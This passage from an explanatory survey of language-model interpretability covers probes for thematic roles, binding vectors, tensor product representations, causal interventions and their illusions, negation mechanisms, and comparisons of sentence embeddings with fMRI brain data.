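Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off neurons that responded selectively to agents. GPT-2 Small's score on questions about agents fell by 9.4 points, but GPT-2 Medium's fell by only 0.8. In the Pythia family, the score fell by 8.3 points for the model with 70 million parameters and didn't measurably fall for the one with 410 million. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Larger models seem to spread the information over more neurons, so failing to find "agent neurons" in a large model is weak evidence that it lacks a representation of agents.

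"Agent" may also be too coarse a label. In "the man broke the vase" and "the storm broke the vase", both subjects cause the damage, but only the man can act deliberately. Linguists describe such differences with graded proto-role properties. Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2024) used a linear mapping to predict these properties from the vectors of four transformer models, and tested it on verbs in context that it hadn't seen in training. The vectors contained this information, but larger models were not necessarily better.

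### From one event to a whole situation

Understanding a text requires more than identifying the roles in each sentence. A reader who knows that a chest contains only a key can infer from "You pick up the key" that the chest is now empty.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such situations inside BART and T5, two transformers that encode a text and then generate a continuation. One set of texts described someone draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other came from a text adventure game. The researchers trained the models further to continue these texts, froze the models' weights, and then trained linear probes to recover the final state of each object.

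| Probe or baseline | Objects entirely right | Situations entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Beakers: probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Beakers: assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Game: probe on T5 | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Game: assume nothing changed | 74.1% | 9.7% |

Probes on an untrained transformer did about as well as assuming that nothing had changed. Getting a whole situation right is hard partly because the probe must be right about all seven beakers. If it is right about each one 75.5 percent of the time, independently, it gets all seven right about 14 percent of the time (0.755⁷). Errors on single beakers are therefore enough to explain the low figure in the last column.

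Information about a beaker was mostly in the tokens that introduced it. In the game, information about an object was less localised, and a probe that read a different object's tokens did almost as well.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models used these states. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. The edited encoding, which no real text had produced, should describe a situation in which both beakers are empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited encodings.

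This was good early evidence that training on text can produce a rough model of a situation, but it doesn't carry over directly to left-to-right models. The encoders of BART and T5 have no causal mask, so their representation of a beaker's opening description can reflect what happens to the beaker later, which is impossible in a left-to-right model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether left-to-right models gather the whole situation in the last token instead, using texts about objects in seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the last token's residual stream did not encode the contents of all the boxes.

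### Tags that link entities to their properties

If the last token doesn't hold the whole situation, the model needs some way to find the right piece of it when a question comes. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts which state, for example, that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each hidden state, and that a person and a country with matching tags belong together:

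$$z(\text{Alice}) = f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad z(\text{France}) = g(\text{France}) + c_1$$

$$z(\text{Bob}) = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2 \qquad z(\text{Thailand}) = g(\text{Thailand}) + c_2$$

Here *f* and *g* are the parts of the hidden state that represent the person or country itself, and *b* and *c* are the tags, which the paper calls binding vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

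Averaging over many texts gives an estimate of *c*₂ − *c*₁. If the proposal is right, adding this difference to the state for "France" and subtracting it from the state for "Thailand" should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA-30B and scored the answers against the original text.

| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
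|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original matches and the accuracy. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. The tags also worked across tasks. In a version with three people, where chance is 0.33, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags. The effect was stronger in larger models, but on one question-answering task the models used a different mechanism.

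This is strong evidence for the use claim, but it also suggests that a sentence embedding made by summing or averaging hidden states could lose the link between person and country. The sum of the four hidden states above contains both people, both countries and all four tags, and it would contain exactly the same things if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. A sum of word vectors loses word order in the same way. Real hidden states contain more than this formula allows, so the loss is unlikely to be complete. Still, a model can bind people to countries correctly at the token level while its pooled vector hardly shows it.

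Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the tags to build propositional probes, which turn hidden states into explicit statements such as "Bob lives in Thailand". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended the idea to texts in which each person has several properties. One of their examples involves Sean, who comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city gets two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in the order in which the text introduces them:

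| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear method recovered both numbers from the city's hidden state almost perfectly, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the best two directions, the cities form a rough grid like the table.

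The grid also affects the model's answers. Moving a city's hidden state away from its own cell made the model less likely to answer with that city. Shifting the relation number by one made the model favour the city in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

Dai and colleagues checked whether the numbers merely record word order. When they shuffled the later cities but kept the original numbering of the relations, the grid stayed mostly intact. Relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of saying that someone has a job, were also close together. The grid's location differs between topics, so a method fitted to cities doesn't work directly on occupations. Adding a constant shift mostly corrects this.

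They also tried their method on a test for propositional probes. A text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, that the person in Singapore is male, and that the person in Canada is female. The CEO should therefore be linked to "female", regardless of the stereotype. Their method found the right person 95 percent of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94 percent when the text contradicted it, which is better than the average reported for the earlier probes.

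These results concern properties such as where someone lives, but a tag based on the order of introduction is not enough for thematic roles. It would give the cats different numbers in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs are chased by cats", though they are the agent in both. To get the roles right, the model has to combine such a tag with the grammar of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues found that combination with their probes within familiar sentences.

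## Changing the representation and watching the output

Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes could read tense even from networks that didn't need it, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model relies on the information. Testing that takes an intervention, in which the tester changes the information while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose a model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", and a tester wants to know whether it relies on a stored record that the subject is plural. The test has four steps:

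1. Find a candidate, such as a direction along which the hidden states of plural and singular subjects differ.
2. Predict what an edit should do. Changing plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", without making the model forget that the sentence is about keys.
3. Run the model up to a chosen layer, edit the hidden state there, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Repeat the test with random edits of the same size. If they change the answer just as much, there is nothing special about the candidate.

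### Removing, swapping and adding

The edit in step 3 can take three forms. Let *h* be the hidden state, *d* a direction of length 1, and *s* the hidden state from a second sentence. The last column uses *h* = (3, 1), *s* = (−1, 4) and *d* = (1, 0).

| Edit | Formula | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the information | *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d* | (0, 1) |
| Swap in the second sentence's value | *h* + ((*s* − *h*)·*d*)*d* | (−1, 1) |
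| Add a fixed amount β, here 2 | *h* + β*d* | (5, 1) |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, contrasts removal with swapping. Removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information, and swapping tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Adding a direction is useful for steering a model, but it can easily push a state outside the range that real sentences produce.

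Amnesic probing is the best-known removal method. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's final hidden states, deleted the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT predicted the word at each position from the altered states. Its accuracy before any removal was 94 percent.

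| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase starts didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so this result shows only that the last step doesn't need them.

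The random control matters because the method deletes so much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and had to delete 765 directions to remove the detailed part of speech. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so deleting 765 random directions leaves almost nothing. Word accuracy fell to 14.6 percent with the targeted removal and to 4.9 percent with the random one. Because the random removal lowered accuracy more, the result was no evidence, by the method's rule, that BERT used the property.

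More precise methods gave a clearer answer. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average vector and the average of the rest. Removing 45 directions this way lowered word accuracy to 65.4 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9 percent. A second method, LEACE, gave similar results. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output step, accuracy rose to about 97 percent. This suggests that most of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information rather than from unrelated changes.

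### A vector that keeps words and roles together

Removing one property at a time reveals little about how a model represents who chases whom, since that depends on how several words fit together. A tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, explicitly stores such a structure in a vector. It gives each word one vector and each role another. To bind a word to its role, it multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, producing a grid of numbers. It then adds together the grids for all the words in the sentence.

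Two numbers per vector are enough for an example. Let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 2), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. "Cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

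and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To recover the subject, multiply the grid by (½, ½). This vector has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so the object drops out:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}½\\½\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \text{cats} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}½\\½\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \text{dogs}$$

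This step, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers each.

Adding a tag to each hidden state and then summing the results loses track of which tag belongs to which word, as the example of Alice and Bob showed. A TPR multiplies each hidden state by its tag before summing, which preserves the pairing. The grid also stays the same size however long the sentence is, whereas a tensor product of all the words with one another grows with each word.

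### Fitting the structure to a real model

Nobody builds language models this way, but training could still lead them to something equivalent. To test this, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a method called DISCOVER. The researcher first decides which words and roles each input contains. A program then learns a vector for every word and role, along with a matrix *W* and a vector *b*, so that

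$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

is as close as possible to the model's own vector for the same input. Here *f* stands for a word vector, *r* for a role vector and ⊗ for the multiplication above, with the grid written out as a list. *W* and *b* are needed because a real model could stretch or rotate the whole space without changing the structure. Finally, the researcher replaces the model's vector with *E* and checks whether the model still gives the right output.

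In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the substitution worked at least 99.98 percent of the time when the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends. Giving every letter the same role, which ignores order, worked poorly for reversal but well for sorting the letters alphabetically, where their original order doesn't matter. The method can therefore fail when the roles leave out information the task needs.

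McCoy and colleagues then studied the vector that each of seven large language models produces at the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate network to write out the sentence from that vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network was always right, even when they replaced the vector with a TPR that had subject, verb and object roles.

With more varied sentences, roles based on word position fitted the full stop's vector better than grammatical roles did. This held even when the separate network had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the plain sentence. The full stop's vector seems to record mainly the order of the words, so anything that uses the vector would still have to work out who did what.

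Surprisingly, for varied sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the separate network got 71 percent of sentences exactly right from the real vectors but 96 percent from their TPR imitations. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the TPR a clean one. They may be right, but the TPR also has an advantage. The program that builds it receives the words and their positions as input, so the TPR can supply details that the real vector has partly lost. McCoy and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model's vectors contain everything in the TPR.

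In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) also fitted TPRs to embedding models. On sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the fit explained over 90 percent of the variation in the vectors of all three embedding models, including EmbeddingGemma. It explained over 60 percent of the variation in the full-stop vectors of three language models. Since unbinding is a linear operation, they could also calculate linear probes directly from the fit, and these performed about as well as trained ones. But every sentence had the same form, so the subject was always the second word, and the fit can't distinguish a code for subjects from a code for second words.

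### Moving a word inside GPT-OSS

Training a network to read a vector doesn't show how the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS itself perform six tasks: arithmetic, logical deduction, running short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the hidden states of the input in all 25 layers with TPRs, except for the part of the prompt that never changed. In the version that worked best, each token's TPR contained that token and every earlier one, with roles such as "adjective describing the object". GPT-OSS's accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

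This was still a wholesale replacement. The stronger test was to change one part of the structure and leave the rest alone. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the fitted contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}})$$

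If GPT-OSS uses this structure, it should continue as though the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The edits covered every token whose TPR contained the word, in every layer.

Across 31 types of edit, with 100 test cases each, the average success rate was 0.903. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, the edits moved modifiers from the object to the subject:

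| What moved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adjective ("polite") | 0.980 |
| Prepositional phrase ("near the doctor") | 0.892 |
| Relative clause ("who helped the doctor") | 0.958 |

Moving a relative clause could also change the verb form needed in the answer. For example, if "who helped the doctor" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, "helps" has to become "help". Edits also worked in arithmetic, where swapping two numbers or replacing one gave the right new answer about 98 percent of the time.

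The edits might have changed only word positions, so McCoy and colleagues tested pairs of edits that move a word the same distance but between different grammatical roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from the phrase describing the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object to the phrase describing the object. If the edits changed only position, each should also work on the other sentence.

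Matching edits worked 94 to 100 percent of the time. Mismatched edits worked at most 7 percent of the time with prepositional phrases, which is strong evidence for grammatical structure. With relative clauses, they worked up to 61 percent of the time, so position explains part of the effect there. A mismatched edit is a better control than a random vector because, like a matching edit, it is a realistic change to some sentence.

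When McCoy and colleagues edited only the hidden states of the word they were changing, replacing it with another word worked almost as well as before, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently keeps a word's identity mostly at its own token and spreads information about its role over later tokens. The success rates therefore reflect a pattern across many hidden states, and a sentence embedding made from just one of them may not contain that pattern.

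### Combinations that the fit had not seen

A TPR treats "cats" and "subject" as separate parts that combine by a rule. A model could instead have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With enough adjustable parameters, DISCOVER can fit those vectors too, so a good fit on combinations it has already seen doesn't show which kind of representation the model uses.

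McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations of words and roles out when fitting the TPRs. For example, the fit might include "scientist" in other roles but never as a subject, while the test sentences would use it as the subject. If the model had no rule for combining words and roles, the fit could still place all the familiar words, but it could place the remaining *n* words only at random. The probability of placing them all correctly would be 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two words and 1/24 for four.

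The fits to GPT-OSS did much better than this on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. In preliminary tests with two new combinations, where guessing gives 50 percent, accuracy was about 100 percent on all three grammar tasks and 43 percent on arithmetic. A check on a network built with unrelated vectors for every combination confirmed that the test works, because DISCOVER imitated the network well on familiar combinations but failed completely on new ones.

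The full-stop vectors also passed, but only when the fit included a penalty for unnecessary dimensions. In three models, the penalty raised accuracy on five new combinations from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90.

GPT-OSS's training data may have included all these combinations, since the researchers held them back only from the fit. The result shows that the model's vectors follow a rule, but not that the model could handle a word in a role the word never had in the training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often do badly at this, and suggest that networks may develop the rule only for combinations that appear in their training data.

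The study has other limits. The researchers chose the roles by hand, for short sentences from fixed grammars, and intervened on only one large language model. The best-fitting schemes usually had more roles than the alternatives, which gives a fit more freedom, although some schemes fitted better than others with more roles. Several other ways of binding words to roles are special cases of a transformed TPR, so the results can't show which of them GPT-OSS uses, or how it computes the vectors.

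### How models carry out negation

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) started with a failure and looked for its cause, rather than testing whether a model followed a theory of the structure, as McCoy and colleagues did. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, they added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions that a model could answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" A model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain should name some other city, but across eight models, 37 to 71 percent of the answers stayed the same.

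The rate of repeated answers was 37 percent for Gemma 3 27B, 40 for Claude Sonnet 5, 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figure excludes two sets of questions about images. Models may have repeated some answers because they treated the "not" as a mistake, since few people ever ask such a question. But models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it originally, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process negation.

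They studied four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where adding "not" did change the answer. They swapped parts of the attention outputs between the plain and negated questions and found that little of the effect passes directly from "not" to the last token, where the answer forms. Most of it goes through other words, such as "the capital of".

At the last token, negation shifts the hidden state in nearly the same direction whatever the question. In layer 22, the shift for a typical question had a cosine of 0.85 with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift from a negated question's hidden state restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. So one direction accounts for much, but not all, of the effect of "not".

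In the layers that follow, three groups of components turn this shift into a new answer:

- Some attention heads give less weight to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the networks after attention favour a particular city, such as "Paris".

Restoring the selected heads or neurons to their values from the plain question moved the model's preference back towards the original answer more than restoring matched random components did. The neurons tend to promote the same few answers whichever one the question excludes. This works unless the excluded answer is the one they promote most, and models repeated the excluded answer much more often in those cases.

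When the model fails, the same components are active but their effect is too weak. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it repeated the original answer. Doubling the neurons' response to negation in failed cases cut repeated answers from 100 to 58.6 percent. Removing the heads' support for the original answer cut them only to 94.9 percent, so the neurons seem to matter more.

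Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method that requires a stronger correction when the model is more confident. After training on one set of questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85 percent of the time on the other five sets, up from 47 percent. Cao's work on embeddings pointed to a similar weakness. The vectors encoded negation, but it had too little effect on their cosine similarity.

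### When nothing happens

A model may use a piece of information even if editing it has no effect on the output, because the model may have a second copy or later components may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, list it as a complication for any method that relies on reasoning about later effects.

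Suppose two attention heads both signal that the subject is plural, and a later step needs only one of these signals. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that the later step depends on them. Such redundancy could also explain why switching off agent neurons had so little effect in the larger models that Griffiths and Musolesi tested. A tester can look for it by editing several components or layers together and checking whether later components respond to the edit.

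### States the model never enters

The opposite danger is that an edit works only because it puts the model in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how easily this happens. Suppose all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. If a tester combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

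Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all produced states that differed from natural ones. One of these methods was the averaged-difference edit that Feng and Steinhardt used to find tags linking people to countries.

Such a difference is harmless if the direction in which the state has moved doesn't affect later layers, because the output is then the same as for a natural state. It becomes a problem when the unnatural state activates a part of the network that ordinary text never does, because the model can then give the predicted answer through a computation it doesn't normally use. For learned edits, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the difference without making the edits less accurate.

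### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network with three hidden units in which this kind of test goes wrong. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it, while unit 2 would have an effect if it weren't 0. The tester copies values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

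| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with units 1 and 2 copied from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, with only the direction (1, 1, 0) copied | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last edit changes the output to 5, just as copying unit 3 would, but this doesn't show that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0). The edit used the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally 0. To avoid this misleading result, we can drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeat the edit. That leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it doesn't change the output.

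The third row of the table suggests another check. Copying units 1 and 2 in full has no effect, although copying one direction within them changes the output by 4. The rest of their difference lies along (1, −1, 0), and copying that alone changes the output by −4, which cancels the first effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that in real networks the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

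Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a popular method that learns which direction to swap by training the direction so that the swap produces the desired answer. On one benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Researchers had taken this gap as a sign that DAS isolates concepts well, but most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from the largest possible effect to the effect that the network itself produces. They recommend always reporting the whole-state swap for comparison, since it involves no training.

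The edits to GPT-OSS are less vulnerable to this problem because McCoy and colleagues fitted their TPRs to the model's hidden states, not to the outcome of the edits. Yoon and colleagues used DAS for part of their analysis, but their evidence about particular heads and neurons doesn't depend on it.

Researchers disagree about how often such illusions occur in practice. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) challenged the original argument, partly over how common these cases are. Liu and Chen investigated the question by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. No test sentence activated the pathways, so the models behaved as before, but an edit to the representation could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched a pathway off to see whether an edit had depended on it.

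DAS easily found the planted pathways. One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the researchers trained DAS with planted pathways that made some neurons visibly overactive, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways.

The distance from an edited state to the nearest natural state did not expose the false successes. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, so false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

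A better test examines what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen forced every later neuron to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer remained. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at detecting false successes when a pathway made individual neurons unusually active. When each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations helped in only some cases.

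In GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted in them, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for choosing between "is" and "are", but only for a version of DAS barred from using the direction the model normally uses. False successes of this visible kind therefore seem rare unless a tester forces the search away from the real mechanism. The frequency of the less visible kind is unknown.

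## Comparing models with human brains

The tests so far judge a model's vectors by labels, people's ratings or the model's own output. Researchers can also compare the vectors with the brain activity of people who read or hear the same sentences. Someone who has understood a sentence must hold its meaning somewhere in the brain, so a resemblance between the vectors and that person's brain activity might suggest that the vectors capture the meaning too.

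Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve-cell activity by a few seconds. A scan gives one number for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, so the brain's response to a sentence is also a vector. But no voxel corresponds to a particular number in a model's vector, so researchers can either compare tables of similarities between sentences or train a predictor that turns one kind of vector into the other.

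### Two tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the first route. Suppose a tester has four sentences:

- A: The nurse called the pilot
- B: The pilot called the nurse
- C: The tired nurse called the pilot at noon
- D: All the eggs broke

The sentences form six pairs. For each pair, the tester computes the cosine between the model's two vectors and the cosine between the two brain responses. The tester then ranks each list of cosines. These values are invented.

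| Pair | Model | Rank | Brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.21 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.91 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.88 | 3 | 0.16 | 3 |
| A and D | 0.30 | 4 | 0.08 | 4 |
| B and D | 0.28 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. But the only disagreement is on the comparison that matters for roles. The reversed sentence is closest to A in the model, while the same event with added details is closest in the brain.

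Without sentence D, only three pairs remain and the correlation drops to 0.5. A model that ranked those three pairs in reverse order would still score 0.77 on all six, because sentences about nurses are easy to distinguish from sentences about eggs.

RSA works with any representation that gives a similarity for each pair of sentences, including graphs, which have no vectors. When the similarity is a cosine, RSA tests a version of the similarity claim, using brain responses instead of human ratings. It can miss roles that a probe would easily detect.

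### An fMRI study built around word order

For *When word order matters* (2025; revised version published in *eLife*, May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences designed so that easy pairs would not obscure the informative ones. The sentences come in six groups of 18, each based on a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details or substitute a word, and others swap the participants' roles. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are within a group and share most of their words.

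Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the common 3-tesla kind. Most saw each sentence four times. The researchers recruited 39 people but excluded nine for inattention or head movement. The main analysis covered the language network, a set of regions that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, and adjusted for differences in sentence length.

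The study compared the brain data with averaged word vectors, five transformers, the role-by-role hybrid from the STS3k study, and meaning graphs. A meaning graph links an event to its participants, and two sentences are similar if their graphs share many links. The transformer figures are averages of the five models' correlations. The table gives results for pairs within a group, along with each method's agreement with similarity ratings from 486 other people.

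| Method | Correlation with language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |

The brain data matched the researchers' preregistered prediction that the hybrid would come first, the transformers second and the word average last. The transformers differed significantly from both the hybrid and the word average, but the hybrid's lead over the meaning graphs was not significant. Every transformer had a negative correlation except DefSent, which had also scored highest among the transformers on STS3k.

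Over all 5,778 pairs, every method had a positive correlation, and the differences between methods were mostly small. The transformers differed from the word average by 0.001 and from the hybrid by 0.009, while the meaning graphs scored 0.043 higher than the hybrid. A study that used only ordinary, unrelated sentences could easily have missed the contrast in the table.

### How much the small correlations show

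The effects are small. A correlation of 0.070 means the hybrid's ranking accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the brain's ranking. Noise in fMRI lowers every correlation, so the hybrid may be a better model of the brain than this suggests, but many other factors could also explain why two brain responses are similar.

More troublingly, people's similarity ratings had a correlation close to zero with the brain data for these pairs. The ratings were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.954, so disagreement between raters can't explain this. Noise in the scans can't fully explain it either, because the same scans gave a correlation of −0.204 for the word average.

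Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differed too much. The raters compared many pairs of similar sentences and looked for differences, whereas the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the brain data a weaker standard for meaning. If the scans don't reflect how people judge these sentences, a model can match the scans without matching the judgments, or the reverse.

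The word average shows the same split between ratings and brain responses. Its correlation with people's ratings was negative on STS3k's adversarial pairs, but here it is 0.437, so word overlap is a fair guide to how similar people find these sentences. Its correlation with brain responses is negative, so something besides judged similarity must be affecting those responses.

Sentence length is one possible explanation for the hybrid's advantage. Long sentences produced similar brain activity whatever they were about, and sentences with added details are long. The researchers adjusted for this in a further analysis and found much the same pattern. However, they point out that the long sentences contain similar sets of roles. The hybrid gave a role 0.5 plus the cosine if both sentences had it, and 0 if only one did. Part of its advantage could therefore come from matching which roles the sentences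 have, such as a time or a place, rather than what fills them.

### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews published with *When word order matters*, one reviewer objected that a low RSA correlation doesn't show that transformers fail to encode syntax, and suggested a linear classifier as a more direct test. The authors agreed that transformers encode sentence structure. They claim that transformer embeddings arrange sentences differently from the brain. This claim is compatible with the successful role probes described earlier.

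Another reviewer worried that the methods might be picking up what the sentences looked like on the screen, since the correlations with the structure-based methods were strongest in the visual cortex. When the analysis was repeated with an adjustment for similarities in the visual cortex, the four methods still ranked in the same order, and the correlations fell more for most transformers than for the hybrid.

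The same reviewer noted that the second layer of the transformer Llama 3 did best across all pairs. Its lead disappeared after the visual adjustment.

The choice of similarity measure is harder to dismiss, because the same meaning graphs correlated positively with brain data under one measure and negatively under another. The authors accept that each result applies to the combination of a model and a similarity measure.

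The researchers declined a request to analyse the role swaps separately, because comparisons between different kinds of pair distinguish the methods, and a smaller set would have less statistical power. Their reasons are reasonable, but the same ambiguity remains as in STS3k, where a score could depend mostly on how a method ranks swaps against other pairs.

### Predicting brain activity from vectors

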